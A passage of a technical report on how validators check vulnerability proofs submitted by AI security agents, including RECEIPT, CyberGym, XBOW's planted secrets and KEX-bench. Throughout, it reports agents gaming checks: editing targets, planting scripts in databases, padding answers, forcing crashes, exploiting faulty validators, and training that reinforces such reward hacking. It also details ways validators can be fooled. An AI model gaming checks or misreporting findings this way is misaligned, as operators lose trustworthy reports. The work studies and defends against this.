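The honest and tampering policies from the earlier example show how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model tampers in 10% of its runs, and each round of training produces a new model that tampers as often as the previous model's accepted runs did. Tampering gets five times as many acceptances per run as honest search, so each round multiplies the odds of tampering by five.

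| Rounds of training | Runs with tampering | Accepted proofs per 100 runs | Real bugs per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 28 | 18 |
| 1 | 36% | 49 | 13 |
| 2 | 74% | 79 | 5 |
| 3 | 93% | 95 | 1 |

An operator who watched only the acceptances would see steady improvement. Real training methods change a model more gradually, and they can't reinforce tampering if the model never tampers. Hard targets increase the risk. If honest search succeeded in only 1% of runs, the odds of tampering would rise a hundredfold per round.

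*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures a similar effect outside security testing. The researchers trained a small language model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. They could compute the true reasons exactly, so they could train the model on a faulty validator and still score every answer correctly. One validator checked only whether the cited reasons were enough to determine the decision, and ignored irrelevant additions.

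The model learned to pad its answers. One late answer cited eight features of a request when only three determined the decision. On 96 new cases, the faulty validator's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the correct score averaged 0.871. In all ten replication runs, training with the faulty validator led to lower true performance than correct training, though the size of the gap varied.

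Training with a validator that accepts too much doesn't always lead a model to exploit it. Another validator in the same study checked only whether the answer stated the right decision. Almost every answer soon passed, so the model couldn't learn from differences between attempts, and 137 of 150 training steps had no effect.

Developers of other systems have seen models learn such exploits and have had some success in stopping them. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned during training to insert increasingly complex code into its actions, so that the language model judging them made mistakes. Adding a style check fixed the problem. A stronger judge also helped in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but a panel of reference models still rejected 15 to 28% of the points that the training judge had newly credited.

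Developers already use validators as rewards in security training. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learns to gain full administrator rights on Linux machines and is rewarded mainly for verified success. The paper mentions reward hacking only as a possible failure. Training for the MiMo-V2.6 models included reproducing known vulnerabilities and rewarded crashes of the right type in the right place. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) warns that training can reinforce reward hacking, and reports that confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of runs. But the hacks it describes involve copying published fixes in software-repair tasks, and security tasks made up only 4% of the training. The 2% figure therefore gives little indication of how often a false crash proof earned a reward.

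The claim that such training makes bug-hunting agents submit more false proofs is inferred from other kinds of tasks. AISI found no consistent link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and suggests that the details of training matter more. This fits the inference but doesn't test it. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same targets, some with a sound validator and some with a faulty one, and then compare how many false proofs they submit on new targets under identical checks.

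## Re-running a proof in a clean copy of the target

In independent re-execution, the validator runs the submitted proof in a fresh, unmodified copy of the target that the agent doesn't control. The validator therefore doesn't need to find out what the agent did to the copy the agent used. This carries out the counterfactual test directly, because the validator leaves out B, the changes that no attacker could make, and checks whether T + A still fails.

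For the picture reader, the validator builds the program from its published source and runs the agent's 46-byte file using the validator's own command and sanitizer. This build would include any check the agent had deleted, and an invented sanitizer report would make no difference because the validator produces its own.

The method fails if the validator copies too much from the agent's environment. If it copied the agent's compiled program to save time, it would be testing a program without the check. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a general coding task, where copying the agent's whole working folder into a clean sandbox let submitted tests replace the genuine ones.

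Proofs are harder to re-run for web applications. A cross-site scripting attack involves an attacker, a victim, their accounts, a browser and the application's stored data, and an agent with full access can interfere with all of these. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks this bug class first. Lyu and colleagues designed their validator, RECEIPT, specifically for cross-site scripting.

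### Two copies and one channel

RECEIPT keeps two running copies of the application, each in its own container. A submission goes through these steps:

1. The agent explores the first copy. It can read and edit the source, run commands on the server, log in to every test account and control a browser. Its changes stay in place unless it asks for a reset.
2. The agent submits a proof with three parts: an attacker script, a web address for the victim to open, and a list of things the victim does there. Nothing else passes from the first copy to the second.
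3. RECEIPT restores the second copy from a saved snapshot. In this copy, every configured account with more privileges than the attacker has a password that the agent has never seen.
4. RECEIPT generates a random token for this attempt and gives it to the attacker script.
5. The attacker script runs in a separate container. It can send web requests to the application, but it has no command line on the server and no direct access to the database or files.
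6. RECEIPT opens the address in a real browser, logged in as the victim if the role requires it, and performs the listed actions.
7. RECEIPT accepts the proof only if a script on the page calls a special function with the token.

After a rejection, the agent receives structured feedback and can continue searching. The verdict does not involve a language model, so the same proof, snapshot and roles should produce the same result each time.

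The two halves of the proof have different limits. The attacker script may contain any code, because a real attacker can run anything on their own computer, and RECEIPT restricts only what the script can reach. The victim's half may not contain code, only a list of ordinary actions such as clicking, filling in a field, selecting, scrolling and waiting, each tied to an element of the page. If the agent could supply code here, it could put a script directly into the victim's page, as it did when it controlled the test browser.

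RECEIPT adds the special function to the victim's browser before the page loads. Because the token is new each time, a script left over from an earlier attempt can't trigger an acceptance. But the token doesn't show how the script reached the page. The attacker script knows the token, so the evidence is only as reliable as the limits on where that script can send it.

The victim's web address is a possible weak point, because the agent supplies it. RECEIPT strips login details from the address, but Lyu and colleagues describe no check on its type or host. Without such a check, an address beginning with "javascript:" might pass, as one did with XBOW's validator.

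### A comment written straight into the database

Suppose a discussion site removes scripts from comments before storing them but displays stored comments unchanged. An agent posts a comment containing a script, and the site removes the script. The agent then writes the original comment directly into the database, and the script runs in the agent's test browser.

To get the finding past RECEIPT, the agent submits the address of the discussion page with an attacker script that does nothing, since the comment is already in the first copy. RECEIPT restores the second copy from a snapshot that never contained the comment, so the page loads normally and nothing calls the special function. The false finding therefore fails even if no one notices the database command.

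The agent might respond by moving the database command into the attacker script. This fails at a different step, because the attacker script's container has no access to the database. The agent could then have the attacker script post the comment through the ordinary form. RECEIPT allows that, but the site again removes the script embedded in the comment, so the attack fails for the same reason it would fail for a real attacker.

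If the form did let some scripts through, this last submission could pass despite the agent's earlier cheating. RECEIPT checks only the proof, so an agent can use the database to test an idea quickly and then look for a way to carry it out through the form.

### A script that runs for the wrong person

Re-running a proof in a clean copy does not catch another kind of false finding, which Lyu and colleagues call "threat-model mismatch". The application really does deliver the script, and the script runs, but the attacker or the victim is the wrong person.

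For instance, the discussion site may let its administrator add custom HTML to the footer of every page. The agent knows the administrator's password from its exploration. Its attacker script logs in through the normal login page and adds JavaScript to the footer, which runs when a visitor opens the site. This works in a fresh copy using only web requests, but it isn't a vulnerability, because the site trusts its administrator to decide what appears on its pages.

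A proof can also target the wrong victim. In "self-XSS", a script runs only in the browser of the person who entered it, so that person can attack only their own account and gains nothing.

RECEIPT deals with both cases by fixing the roles before the search starts. For each application, the researchers recorded who the attacker and victim are, using the project's security documentation where it existed. The attacker might be an anonymous visitor or an ordinary user, and the victim an administrator. The changed passwords stop the attacker script from logging in as anyone more powerful. RECEIPT creates the victim's browser session itself. It also removes login details from the submitted address, which prevents the agent from switching the victim to a different account.

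Changing the passwords makes a proof that hard-codes an administrator's password fail, but it limits only the access the attacker starts with. If the attacker script exploits a flaw in the application to become an administrator during the re-run, for example by obtaining the new password, RECEIPT accepts a script that it plants with that access. This is correct, because an outsider could do the same.

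Lyu and colleagues class threat-model mismatch as reward hacking, along with edits to the application and scripts placed in the test browser. The label is less convincing for threat-model mismatch. They point out that agents often receive administrator credentials by default to explore the whole application. An agent that uses those credentials may have misunderstood who the attacker was supposed to be.

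Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, independently ran into similar problems. Their agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications and ran a proof of each vulnerability against a local copy of the application. A second group of agents kept only the bugs that a remote attacker could control, which removed about half of the reports. The researchers checked the rest by hand and still found many false positives, but give no count.

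One report described an automated job on the code-hosting site GitHub that revealed cloud-service passwords when it ran. Only a developer who already had access to the organisation's GitHub credentials could start the job. Re-running the proof in a clean copy would reveal the passwords again, so only a rule about who may start the job would expose the mistake.

Another report would be hard to judge even for a validator with fixed roles. An outside application had permission to access two users' accounts, and the agent concluded that one user could now read the other's data, but the application's rules allowed both users to see the same data. A re-run with the correct attacker account and no special privileges would still show this access, so the validator would need those rules to reject the report. Cross-site scripting is easier to check because an ordinary user almost never has permission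 to run scripts in someone else's browser.

### How a genuine finding survives

Restrictions like these would be of little use if they also blocked real attacks. RECEIPT confirmed a bug in Docmost, a wiki program that lets users attach SVG files to pages. SVG images can contain scripts, so letting a browser open an uploaded SVG directly is risky.

Docmost also has a public address for profile pictures and logos, intended for safe formats such as JPG and PNG. The code behind it checked that the last part of the requested file name looked like a random identifier, but did not check the earlier parts of the path for instructions to move up a folder. An attacker could therefore upload an SVG containing a script as an ordinary attachment, and if a victim opened it through this address, their browser would run the script.

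Finding the bug required connecting two distant pieces of code, which is easier for an agent that can read the source, but the proof doesn't rely on that access. In the clean copy, the attacker script logs in as an ordinary user, creates some content and uploads a harmless file to learn where Docmost stores attachments. It then uploads the malicious SVG and assembles the SVG's address. When a victim with no account opens the address, the script inside the SVG runs immediately, so the list of victim actions is empty.

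The harmless upload also shows why the attacker script needs to be a program. The storage location presumably differs between copies, so a fixed recording of the agent's earlier requests would point to a folder that doesn't exist in the new copy. The script can read the new location from the application's response and use it in the next step.

An agent could have gotten the same SVG to run by copying it into the profile-picture folder from the server's command line. The browser would have shown the same result, but the proof would not have tested the actual bug, a flaw in the path check. Docmost's maintainers acknowledged the bug and patched it.

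### What each restriction contributed

Lyu and colleagues ran an ablation experiment to see which parts of the design mattered. They tested the same agent and model on the same 27 applications with five versions of the validator, adding one restriction at a time.

| Validator | Reports | Real | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent judges its own findings | 11 | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| Browser check in place of the agent's judgement | 111 | 10 | 101 | 9% |
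| Browser check and a clean copy | 67 | 13 | 54 | 19% |
| The same, with limits on the proof | 32 | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| The same, with separate roles (full RECEIPT) | 14 | 14 | 0 | 100% |

The browser check doubled the number of real findings, but precision fell from 45% to 9%, so someone reading the reports would have had to go through about eleven for each real bug, up from about two. Lyu and colleagues say the agent found few real bugs when it judged its own work because it tended to convince itself that it had succeeded and stop early. The browser check rejected such claims, which kept the agent working, but the agent could also pass the check by changing the database or files.

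Adding a clean copy roughly halved the number of false reports, but about four reports in five were still false. The clean copy removes whatever the agent planted while exploring. Tricks contained in the proof itself, such as code that inserts a script into the victim's browser or a login with the administrator's password, work just as well there.

The limits on the proof reduced false reports from 54 to 18. Those 18 were still more than half of the reports that were left, and they disappeared once RECEIPT enforced the roles. This is probably the most useful result in the table for an operator who already re-runs proofs in fresh containers, because even carefully isolated re-runs can pass more false reports than true ones if nobody has specified who the attacker is.

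The number of real findings rose from 10 to 13 and then to 14 as the validator became stricter. A stricter validator can only remove reports from a fixed set, so the agent must have searched differently in each version, perhaps because it kept working after its proofs were rejected. The differences between rows therefore don't show how many proofs each restriction rejected. The rise from 13 to 14 could also be chance, since another run of the same agent might easily find one bug more or fewer.

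Lyu and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism is sufficient, and the table supports this for the combinations they tested. However, they did not remove restrictions one at a time from the full design, so it is unclear how many false reports would return if, for example, an operator kept the roles and the limits on the proof but reused the agent's copy of the application.

### Tests on 95 targets

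Lyu and colleagues also ran the full system on the latest releases of 50 open-source web applications, including the 27 from the ablation. Each run was limited to $20 and five hours. RECEIPT accepted 30 findings, all of them real. When the same agent judged its own findings on the same applications, it reported 27 findings, of which 10 were real. Only four of those 10 came with a proof that worked as submitted, and the researchers had to repair the proofs for the other six by hand.

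Thirty out of thirty is a strong result, but it doesn't establish that precision is exactly 100%. If each accepted finding were independently real with probability p, the chance of seeing 30 real findings in a row would be

p³⁰

A validator that was wrong in one of every twenty acceptances (p = 0.95) would produce a perfect score like this about 21% of the time, and one that was wrong in one of every ten (p = 0.90) would do so about 4% of the time.

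The researchers also checked the findings manually. They counted a finding as real if the attacker's script ran in the victim's browser under the intended roles, which is nearly the same condition RECEIPT enforces. This check could catch a proof that had tricked the browser or escaped its restrictions. It would be less likely to catch a mistake in the roles, because it used the same roles as the validator.

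Evidence from outside the team supports 18 of the 30 findings. Six were already known but still unpatched. The other 24 were previously unknown, and maintainers had acknowledged 12 of them and either patched them or scheduled a patch. Lyu and colleagues report no outside confirmation for the remaining 12, though some maintainers may just not have replied yet.

Three conventional scanners, which test a running application from the outside, found no real cross-site scripting bugs on the same 50 applications. ZAP raised 22 alerts and YuraScanner raised 10, but none led to a script running when the researchers tried them by hand. Depending on the tool, the scanners got no further than pages such as the login screen on 19 to 28 of the 50 applications.

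This comparison isn't a clean test of whether the agent should keep its access to the source and the server. The scanners differ from the agent in many other ways, and the researchers did not run the same agent without the source code or command line. Without them, the agent might have fewer ways to cheat and still find many of the bugs.

Another test measured how many known bugs the system could find. Lyu and colleagues prepared 45 targets from 34 applications, each containing a published cross-site scripting vulnerability that the agent had to find without hints. They chose only vulnerabilities published after the model's training data ended in August 2025, removed the later development history, and blocked internet access. The system found the published vulnerability in 16 targets (36%) and a different real bug in another six. It confirmed nothing in the remaining 23, and it accepted no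 false findings.

All these results come from one agent and one model, and a newer model should find more bugs. It might also be better at finding weaknesses in the validator, such as a way out of the attacker script's container. The passwords and the fresh copy work even if the agent is dishonest, as long as the containers keep it out. The experiments did not test the containers against an agent trying hard to break through.

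### Wrong roles and contaminated copies

RECEIPT can accept a false finding if someone gives it the wrong roles. This could easily happen with WordPress, the publishing software, because administrators and editors may put scripts in their pages and posts by default, as WPScan's *Why Admin XSS Is a Valid Security Issue* explains. Many people who report vulnerabilities don't know this, so WordPress' *Reporting Security Vulnerabilities* advises testers to use an account with fewer privileges, such as an Author, whose content the software filters.

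Whether WordPress trusts an administrator depends on the configuration. When several sites share one WordPress installation, only "Super Admins" may publish unfiltered HTML, and WordPress treats the administrators of individual sites as untrusted. A validator that gave the attacker an administrator's account on an ordinary single site would produce false findings. On a shared installation, the same account could be the right choice, and leaving it out would hide real bugs. WPScan also argues that some bugs affecting only administrators are valid, so a blanket rule against them would be wrong too.

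Some of RECEIPT's own findings involve this kind of judgement. In a bug in the application Wallos, both the attacker and the victim are administrators. In an Audiobookshelf bug, an administrator attacks an ordinary user. Lyu and colleagues say that threat models usually treat administrators as trusted. The maintainers patched the first bug and acknowledged the second, which suggests they considered both to be real problems. To reduce errors, the researchers excluded roles that a project's documentation trusts to write HTML and fixed all roles before each run, so nobody could adjust them later to suit a result.

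The supposedly clean copy, T, can also be wrong. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a snapshot might contain data that a normal installation would not have. For example, whoever prepared it might have left in a demonstration account with a weak password, or switched off a protection during set-up. RECEIPT would restore the same mistake before every attempt, so repeating the test would give the same wrong answer.

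This risk is greater when agents prepare the copy. In the work by Bajaj and colleagues, agents both set up the local installations and attacked them. Some of the bugs they reported were exploitable only in a test environment, because the agents had missed settings or conditions that distinguish it from a live one. The researchers recommend test environments that mirror the live system, which is sound advice but requires knowing how real users run the software.

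In *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026), an agent prepares the environment from templates, and ordinary programs check that the version, dependencies and settings match the suspected bug. People then review every environment by hand. The system treats the agent that writes the attack as an untrusted outsider and lets it reach the target only over the network. One environment can serve many suspected bugs, so people review few environments and can spend less time on individual reports.

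Their system accepted 510 proofs of working attacks across 50 open-source projects. The team selected 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and had received 12 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue by the time of the paper. They do not report how many of the 100 were false, so their precision can't be compared with RECEIPT's.

Antiproof leaves out cross-site scripting because an attacker may control the code in the browser. RECEIPT's list of victim actions is meant to solve this problem. Antiproof can look for an attack's effects on the server, which the attacking agent cannot edit directly. In cross-site scripting, the effect appears in a browser, so the validator must operate that browser itself and refuse any code the agent supplies for it.

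Even with correct roles and an accurate copy, an accepted proof doesn't show that the attack would work on every real site. An operator may have protected the application with a web application firewall, which blocks requests that look like attacks. The bug is still in the application, but the danger to that operator's users may be smaller. Lyu and colleagues leave people to judge whether such outside defences would stop a particular attack.

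### Missed bugs and wrongly rejected proofs

RECEIPT did not find the published vulnerability in 29 of the 45 targets. A miss can occur because the agent never finds the bug or never writes a working attack, and a better model would help with that. It can also occur because the validator wrongly rejects a valid proof, and fixing that would require changing the validator.

Let s be the share of known bugs for which the agent submits a valid proof, and r the share of those bugs for which RECEIPT wrongly rejects every valid proof. Then

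share recovered = s × (1 − r)

The measured value of 0.36 doesn't determine s. If RECEIPT never rejects valid proofs, s is also 0.36. If it loses one bug in five by rejecting valid proofs, s is about 0.44, and the agent is better at finding bugs than the results suggest.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the 23 targets with no confirmed bug to the search. They say the agent did not identify the vulnerable code in some targets, and in others suspected a problem but failed to write a proof that RECEIPT accepted. The second group could include valid proofs that RECEIPT rejected, but they do not report how many targets belong to each group or a separate measurement of wrongful rejections.

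RECEIPT's design makes it likely to reject some real bugs. The attacker script must create everything the attack needs, starting from the snapshot. RECEIPT would therefore reject a bug that appears only after an administrator switches on an optional feature, if the feature is off in the snapshot and the attacker can't switch it on. It would also reject an attack that needs the victim to do something outside the permitted list, and it might reject one that depends on rare timing. RECEIPT also requires a version of the Chromium browser with debugging access, so it doesn't cover browsers built into mobile apps.

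Some indirect evidence suggests that the restrictions do not block many real attacks. In the ablation, the number of real findings never fell as the validator became stricter. But those were separate runs, and an agent that receives feedback can replace a rejected proof with one that fits the rules. RECEIPT could therefore have rejected valid proofs without the total falling, particularly for bugs that the agent then gave up on.

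A rejection should therefore not count as evidence that the software is safe. Shakevsky and colleagues define a rejection by their validator to mean only that this attempt failed to demonstrate the attack. In their scan, 1,212 suspected bugs passed a check for a violated security property, and 510 of those passed the stricter check for a working attack. Some of the other 702 may be harmless, while others may need an attack the agent did not think of.

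Wrongful rejections would be fairly easy to measure for known bugs. A person could take an exploit for each of the 45 published vulnerabilities, confirm that it works in an ordinary installation, rewrite it as an attacker script, a web address and a list of victim actions, and submit it to RECEIPT. Every rejection would then point to a limit in the validator, its snapshot or its roles. A person would have to write the submissions because, if an agent wrote them, a rejection could also result from the agent's failure to exploit the bug.

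## Success signals that are hard to forge

A validator that runs a proof in a clean copy still needs a test for success. A script can print any phrase the validator searches for, but it can produce a sanitizer report from the validator's own build of the target only by making that program fail.

The table ranks signals roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

| What the validator observes | What an agent needs in order to fake it |
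|---|---|
| A phrase in the proof's output | Control of that output |
| Any crash | Control of how the program is called, or any other fault |
| A crash that a repaired version does not have | Another fault that the same update removed |
| A crash of a given type in a given function | Another fault of that type in that function |
| A delay that the validator measures | Another way to slow the response |
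| A random secret inside the target | Another route to the secret |
| A random value in protected memory, which the validator reads itself | Control of the system or of the validator's access to it |

### Comparing the target with a repaired version

A crash is weak evidence of a vulnerability if the proof can call the program in any way. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examines proofs that language-model agents wrote for known vulnerabilities. One proof was for a 2020 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that an attacker triggers with a malformed message. Instead of sending such a message, the proof called a library function with a null pointer in place of a required object, which crashes any version, patched or not. A comment in the proof contained the words "simulate vulnerability".

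Running the proof on the repaired version exposed the problem, because that version crashed too. The researchers tested five proofs this way, and four still gave the claimed signal after the fix. Three of the four forced the failure themselves, and in the other case the check counted a deliberate panic as the bug. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate. The researchers also ran 19 proofs with control inputs that should not produce the signal. Nine passed, seven revealed a faulty check, and three gave no usable result.

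The largest use of such comparisons is a benchmark by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*. It contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, each with a build from before the fix and one from after it. The agent receives a description of the vulnerability and the old source code, and submits an input. In the notation of *CyberFactory* (2026), slightly simplified, b⁻ is the old build, b⁺ is the repaired one, and an input x passes if

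accepted(x) = crash(b⁻, x) and not crash(b⁺, x)

The 46-byte file should crash the old version of the picture reader, while the repaired version should reject the long caption and exit normally. A file that crashes both versions fails the test.

Comparing a program's behavior before and after a fix gives much stronger evidence when the agent can submit only an input, such as a picture file. A script could pass this check by looking up the version number and failing only on the old one, or by searching the source code for the faulty line. A picture file can do neither, so the program's own code has to behave differently in the two versions.

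Even so, the difference may come from the wrong bug. Suppose the update that fixes the caption function also starts rejecting very wide pictures. A wide picture that crashes the old version for an unrelated reason would then pass the comparison. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) examined 1,286 inputs that had passed CyberGym's comparison. It judged that 89 had triggered something other than the intended bug and that the evidence for another 10 was insufficient. Counting only confirmed hits lowered the success rate from 85.3% to 78.8%.

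Some of these errors come from the benchmark's materials, which Ding and Wu found inconsistent in 22.4% of the tasks. Where they found no inconsistency, 39 of 1,052 passing inputs (3.7%) still triggered the wrong bug. A language model helped with these verdicts, which the researchers say need independent validation. The inputs did crash the old program, so many may have exposed real faults. They don't prove the named vulnerability, but that matters less to someone looking for any bug.

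A newly found bug has no repaired version to compare with. The agent could write a patch, but it would then control both sides of the comparison. A patch that made the picture reader reject every file would stop the crash without showing anything about its cause. The maintainers can run the comparison themselves once they have fixed the bug, but by then they have already had to decide whether to believe the report.

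In CyberGym, some of the agents' inputs crashed the repaired builds as well, and a few crashed the latest versions of the projects. Comparing the original and repaired builds could not explain these crashes, so Wang and colleagues analysed them by hand and identified 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

### Matching the type and place of a crash

The MiMo-V2.6 developers rejected this comparison as a training reward, although their task is similar to CyberGym's. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, an incomplete fix can make the comparison reject a correct proof, and unrelated changes between the two versions can alter the verdict. The developers also rejected language-model judges, which gave different verdicts on the same proof.

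Their validator extracts two details from the sanitizer report produced when the bug was first discovered, the type of error and the topmost function in the chain of calls that belongs to the project. If the write past the end of the block in the picture reader happened inside a standard copying routine, the validator would skip that routine and record "heap buffer overflow" and the name of the caption function. It then runs the agent's input and accepts it only if the resulting error type and function both match.

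This rule takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same report. It also filters out most unrelated crashes, and a large C or C++ project may have dozens of these that an agent can reach. The agent learns the required error type and function from the task description, but it can't write the report itself because the validator produces it by running the program.

The rule can still accept a different overflow in the same function. It can also reject the right bug if a different input makes the damage appear elsewhere. The developers' description of the check includes no measured rate for either error. Like the comparison, the rule needs a bug that someone has already confirmed, so it suits training better than finding new bugs.

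A training reward may also deliberately give credit for the wrong crash. *Mastermind* (2026) uses CyberGym's two builds but awards points for partial progress, so that a model can learn before it solves a whole task. Submitting a proof earns 1.253 points, triggering a wrong crash earns 2.197, and full reproduction earns the most. Only full reproduction counts as solving the task, but a model that cannot achieve it still has an incentive to find some other crash.

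### Effects that the validator measures

Many web vulnerabilities cause no crash. Dolan-Gavitt sorts XBOW's validators by how much they need from the target. Some need a secret placed inside it. Others work on any site from the outside, which makes them useful for bug bounties, where the tester does not control the server.

One of the outside tests checks for SQL injection. The agent has to supply two web requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and one that makes it pause for five. XBOW's ordinary code then sends both requests itself and measures the difference in response time, which should be about four seconds. A pause command that never runs would fail this test, though it would have passed CVE-Bench's original check, which searched the database log.

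To fake the result, an agent would need another way to slow the response, such as sending the second request to a page that takes several seconds to build a large report. A validator could prevent this by requiring the two requests to be identical except for the length of the pause, and by repeating them in random order. The first requirement would be awkward for some real attacks. Dolan-Gavitt notes that an agent can adapt when a site expects encoded input, and encoding may make the two requests differ by more than a single digit.

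XBOW's test for cache poisoning is closer to a controlled experiment. A cache stores copies of pages to serve to later visitors, and an attacker may be able to make it store an error page. The validator first sends a normal request ten times and discards responses that vary. It then changes a part of the request that the cache ignores when it looks up pages, and checks that the site returns an error. It then sends the original request again. If this also returns the error, the cache has stored it. The validator adds a random element to each address so that the test does not break the page for real visitors.

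An open redirect is a link on a trusted site that forwards visitors elsewhere. To confirm one, the validator checks only that the browser starts on the target's site and ends on a domain XBOW chose.

A stricter test for file-reading bugs rejects more false claims but also misses more real bugs. XBOW could ask the agent for a web request that returns the server's password file. This is easy to provide if the bug is real, but a false claim can also pass if the site displays a sample password file. XBOW could instead ask for a Python script that takes any file name and returns that file from the server. The validator can then choose a file that the agent did not expect, so a prepared answer fails. However, a real bug can fail this test if it exposes only files with certain names, or if the agent manages to read one file but can't write a general script.

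### Planted secrets

When the operator controls the target, the validator can store a random string where an attacker should not be able to reach it. XBOW puts such strings in a file on the server, in the application's database, or on a separate web server reachable only from the target's internal network. If the agent returns the string, it has gained access to that location.

The strings are UUIDs, a standard format for random identifiers. A random UUID has 122 random bits, so there are about 5.3 × 10³⁶ possible values. The chance that an agent guesses one in a billion attempts is

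10⁹ / (5.3 × 10³⁶) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁸

The agent therefore has to find the secret, but an agent with a command line on the server could simply open the file. So the validator should plant a new secret in the clean copy, where the proof has only an attacker's access. Recovering the planted secret shows that information left a protected place, whereas RECEIPT's single-use token shows only that a script ran during the current test.

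One secret led to the discovery of a flaw in Apache Druid, a database system. Druid built a web address by joining pieces of text, and the agent inserted an @ sign. In a web address, the text before the @ can hold login details and the text after it names the server. Druid apparently took the agent's text as the server's name, contacted the internal server and returned the secret.

XBOW used both kinds of validator to scan applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. It attacked each application up to 100 times for each suitable class of bug and reported 174 vulnerabilities. Slightly over half were cross-site scripting, which XBOW checks in a browser, so the total is weak evidence of how accurate the planted secrets were.

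Recovering a secret also does not show which vulnerability exposed it. An agent may have reached the secret through a network port that a normal installation keeps closed, in which case it attacked the test set-up rather than the application. Dolan-Gavitt advises operators to open only the ports that an application needs, because models are good at exploiting exposed internal services.

*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combines a secret with a comparison of two versions. Agents receive compiled programs from before and after a fix, without source code, and must work out what changed. The researchers keep separate sanitizer builds of both versions hidden and use them to check whether an input triggers the bug only in the old version. For a full exploit, the agent must also recover a random secret belonging to another machine's administrator.

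The researchers call a matching secret "necessary but insufficient". They read the record of the run and reject secrets that the agent obtained directly from the test environment or through a feature of the target that runs commands by design. Under these rules, Codex with GPT-5.6 triggered the vulnerability in 88 of 100 tasks and completed an exploit in 20. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 triggered the vulnerability in 85 and completed an exploit in 6.

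In four successful runs, Codex judged that the repaired bug in the task was too weak to exploit and exploited a different one. The secret still proved that the attack on the old program was real, but it wasn't evidence about the repaired bug.

### A small library of reviewed checks

Shakevsky and colleagues wrote one check for each ability an attacker might gain, instead of reviewing every proof by hand or writing a new validator for every bug, both of which are slow. They reviewed these checks with help from language models and reused them across bugs and projects. In each check below, s is a new random secret.

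| Claimed ability | What the validator sets up | When it accepts the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Run code | A script that writes s to a file when it runs | The file contains s |
| Read files | A file containing s | The proof returns s |
| Write files | An empty location, and s given to the agent | The file contains s |
| Make the server send requests | A listening server, and s given to the agent | The listener receives s from the target |
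| Bypass a login | A checkpoint that releases s to requests that get through without a login | The proof's output contains s |
| Stop the service | No secret | The target crashes, stops responding or never finishes |

In two of the checks, the agent knows the secret from the start, so the evidence is where the secret appears. The fourth check accepts s only from the target, so an agent can't pass by contacting the server itself, as CVE-Bench agents could.

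The check for running code also depends on file permissions. If an attack could read the script and write to the file, it could copy the secret from one to the other without running anything, so the researchers restrict access to the challenge files.

The last check is the easiest to pass without exploiting a flaw, because an attacker can often just overload the service, as GPT-4o did in a CVE-Bench task. A sound check for this class of attack would need to limit how much the attacker may send.

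These checks run after a weaker one, for which an agent prepares a build for each suspected bug that crashes when the program violates a security rule. The build uses a sanitizer to detect memory errors and assertions written for the particular case, which can be wrong, to detect other bugs. The share of bugs that passed the weaker check and then the stricter one varied widely between projects. In the web server Tomcat, 32 of 34 passed both. In the operating system FreeBSD, 3 of 180 did, perhaps because real memory errors in an operating system can be very hard to exploit.

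### Reading the kernel's memory from outside

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls all its memory. An attacker's program running as an ordinary user should not be able to read or change kernel memory. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can use known kernel bugs to do so. Its benchmark, KEX-bench, ignores a submitted program's reports of success unless they include a value that the validator can check.

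In one Windows task, the validator picks a random location in the kernel's memory and a random 64-bit number, and the agent's program must write the number there. The validator then reads the location with a debugger on a second virtual machine. A crash or a write to the wrong place does not pass. To fake the result, the program would have to control what the debugger reads, which is harder than the task itself.

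On Linux, the benchmark plants random values in kernel memory, which the program must read or overwrite. The values change each time the machine starts, so an answer from an earlier run fails. In another task, the program must report the address where the kernel begins, which Linux randomises. This address is easier to guess than a UUID, because on ordinary PC processors Linux typically chooses among about 500 positions. A program that printed a plausible address without exploiting anything might be right about once in 500 tries.

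Jang and colleagues also tested their validators directly, which few other teams have done. They prepared four working exploits and 104 submissions that should fail, and ran each three times on Linux. The validators accepted all 12 runs of the working exploits and rejected all 312 other runs.

The rejected submissions were not equally demanding. Sixty of those runs did nothing, and 120 involved faults such as a program that did not compile or ran out of time. The other 132 runs were closer to real false confirmations:

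- 60 printed a false success message.
- 60 triggered the bug without gaining the required control.
- 6 used a wrong target or value.
- 6 replayed an old answer.

These runs came from only 44 distinct submissions. The researchers designed them, so they were not a random sample of false proofs, and an agent might think of something the researchers did not. Even with a random sample of that size, zero acceptances would be compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 7% (the 95% upper bound, approximated as 3/44). The researchers did not run an equivalent test of the Windows validator.

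### Proofs that cause the effect themselves

An attacker's input normally reaches a software library through an application, so a proof for a library has to include code that stands in for the application. If success means that a certain command runs, this code can run the command directly.

*A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes VulnSage, a system built for Java and JavaScript libraries. VulnSage has two defences. The first checks the proof before it runs. If the claimed bug is command injection, the validator rejects any proof that directly calls one of the language's functions for running commands, and returns the reason to the agent.

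This would not work for code injection, where the attack is itself code and may need to contain such a call. For these bugs, the validator looks at the chain of function calls when the command runs. The library must appear in that chain, so a command that the proof runs directly does not count.

Both checks probably have gaps. A proof could assemble the name of a forbidden function from fragments, which a simple text search would miss. It could also pass one of its own functions to a harmless library routine, such as one that applies a function to every item in a list. The library would then appear in the call chain even if it had no flaw.

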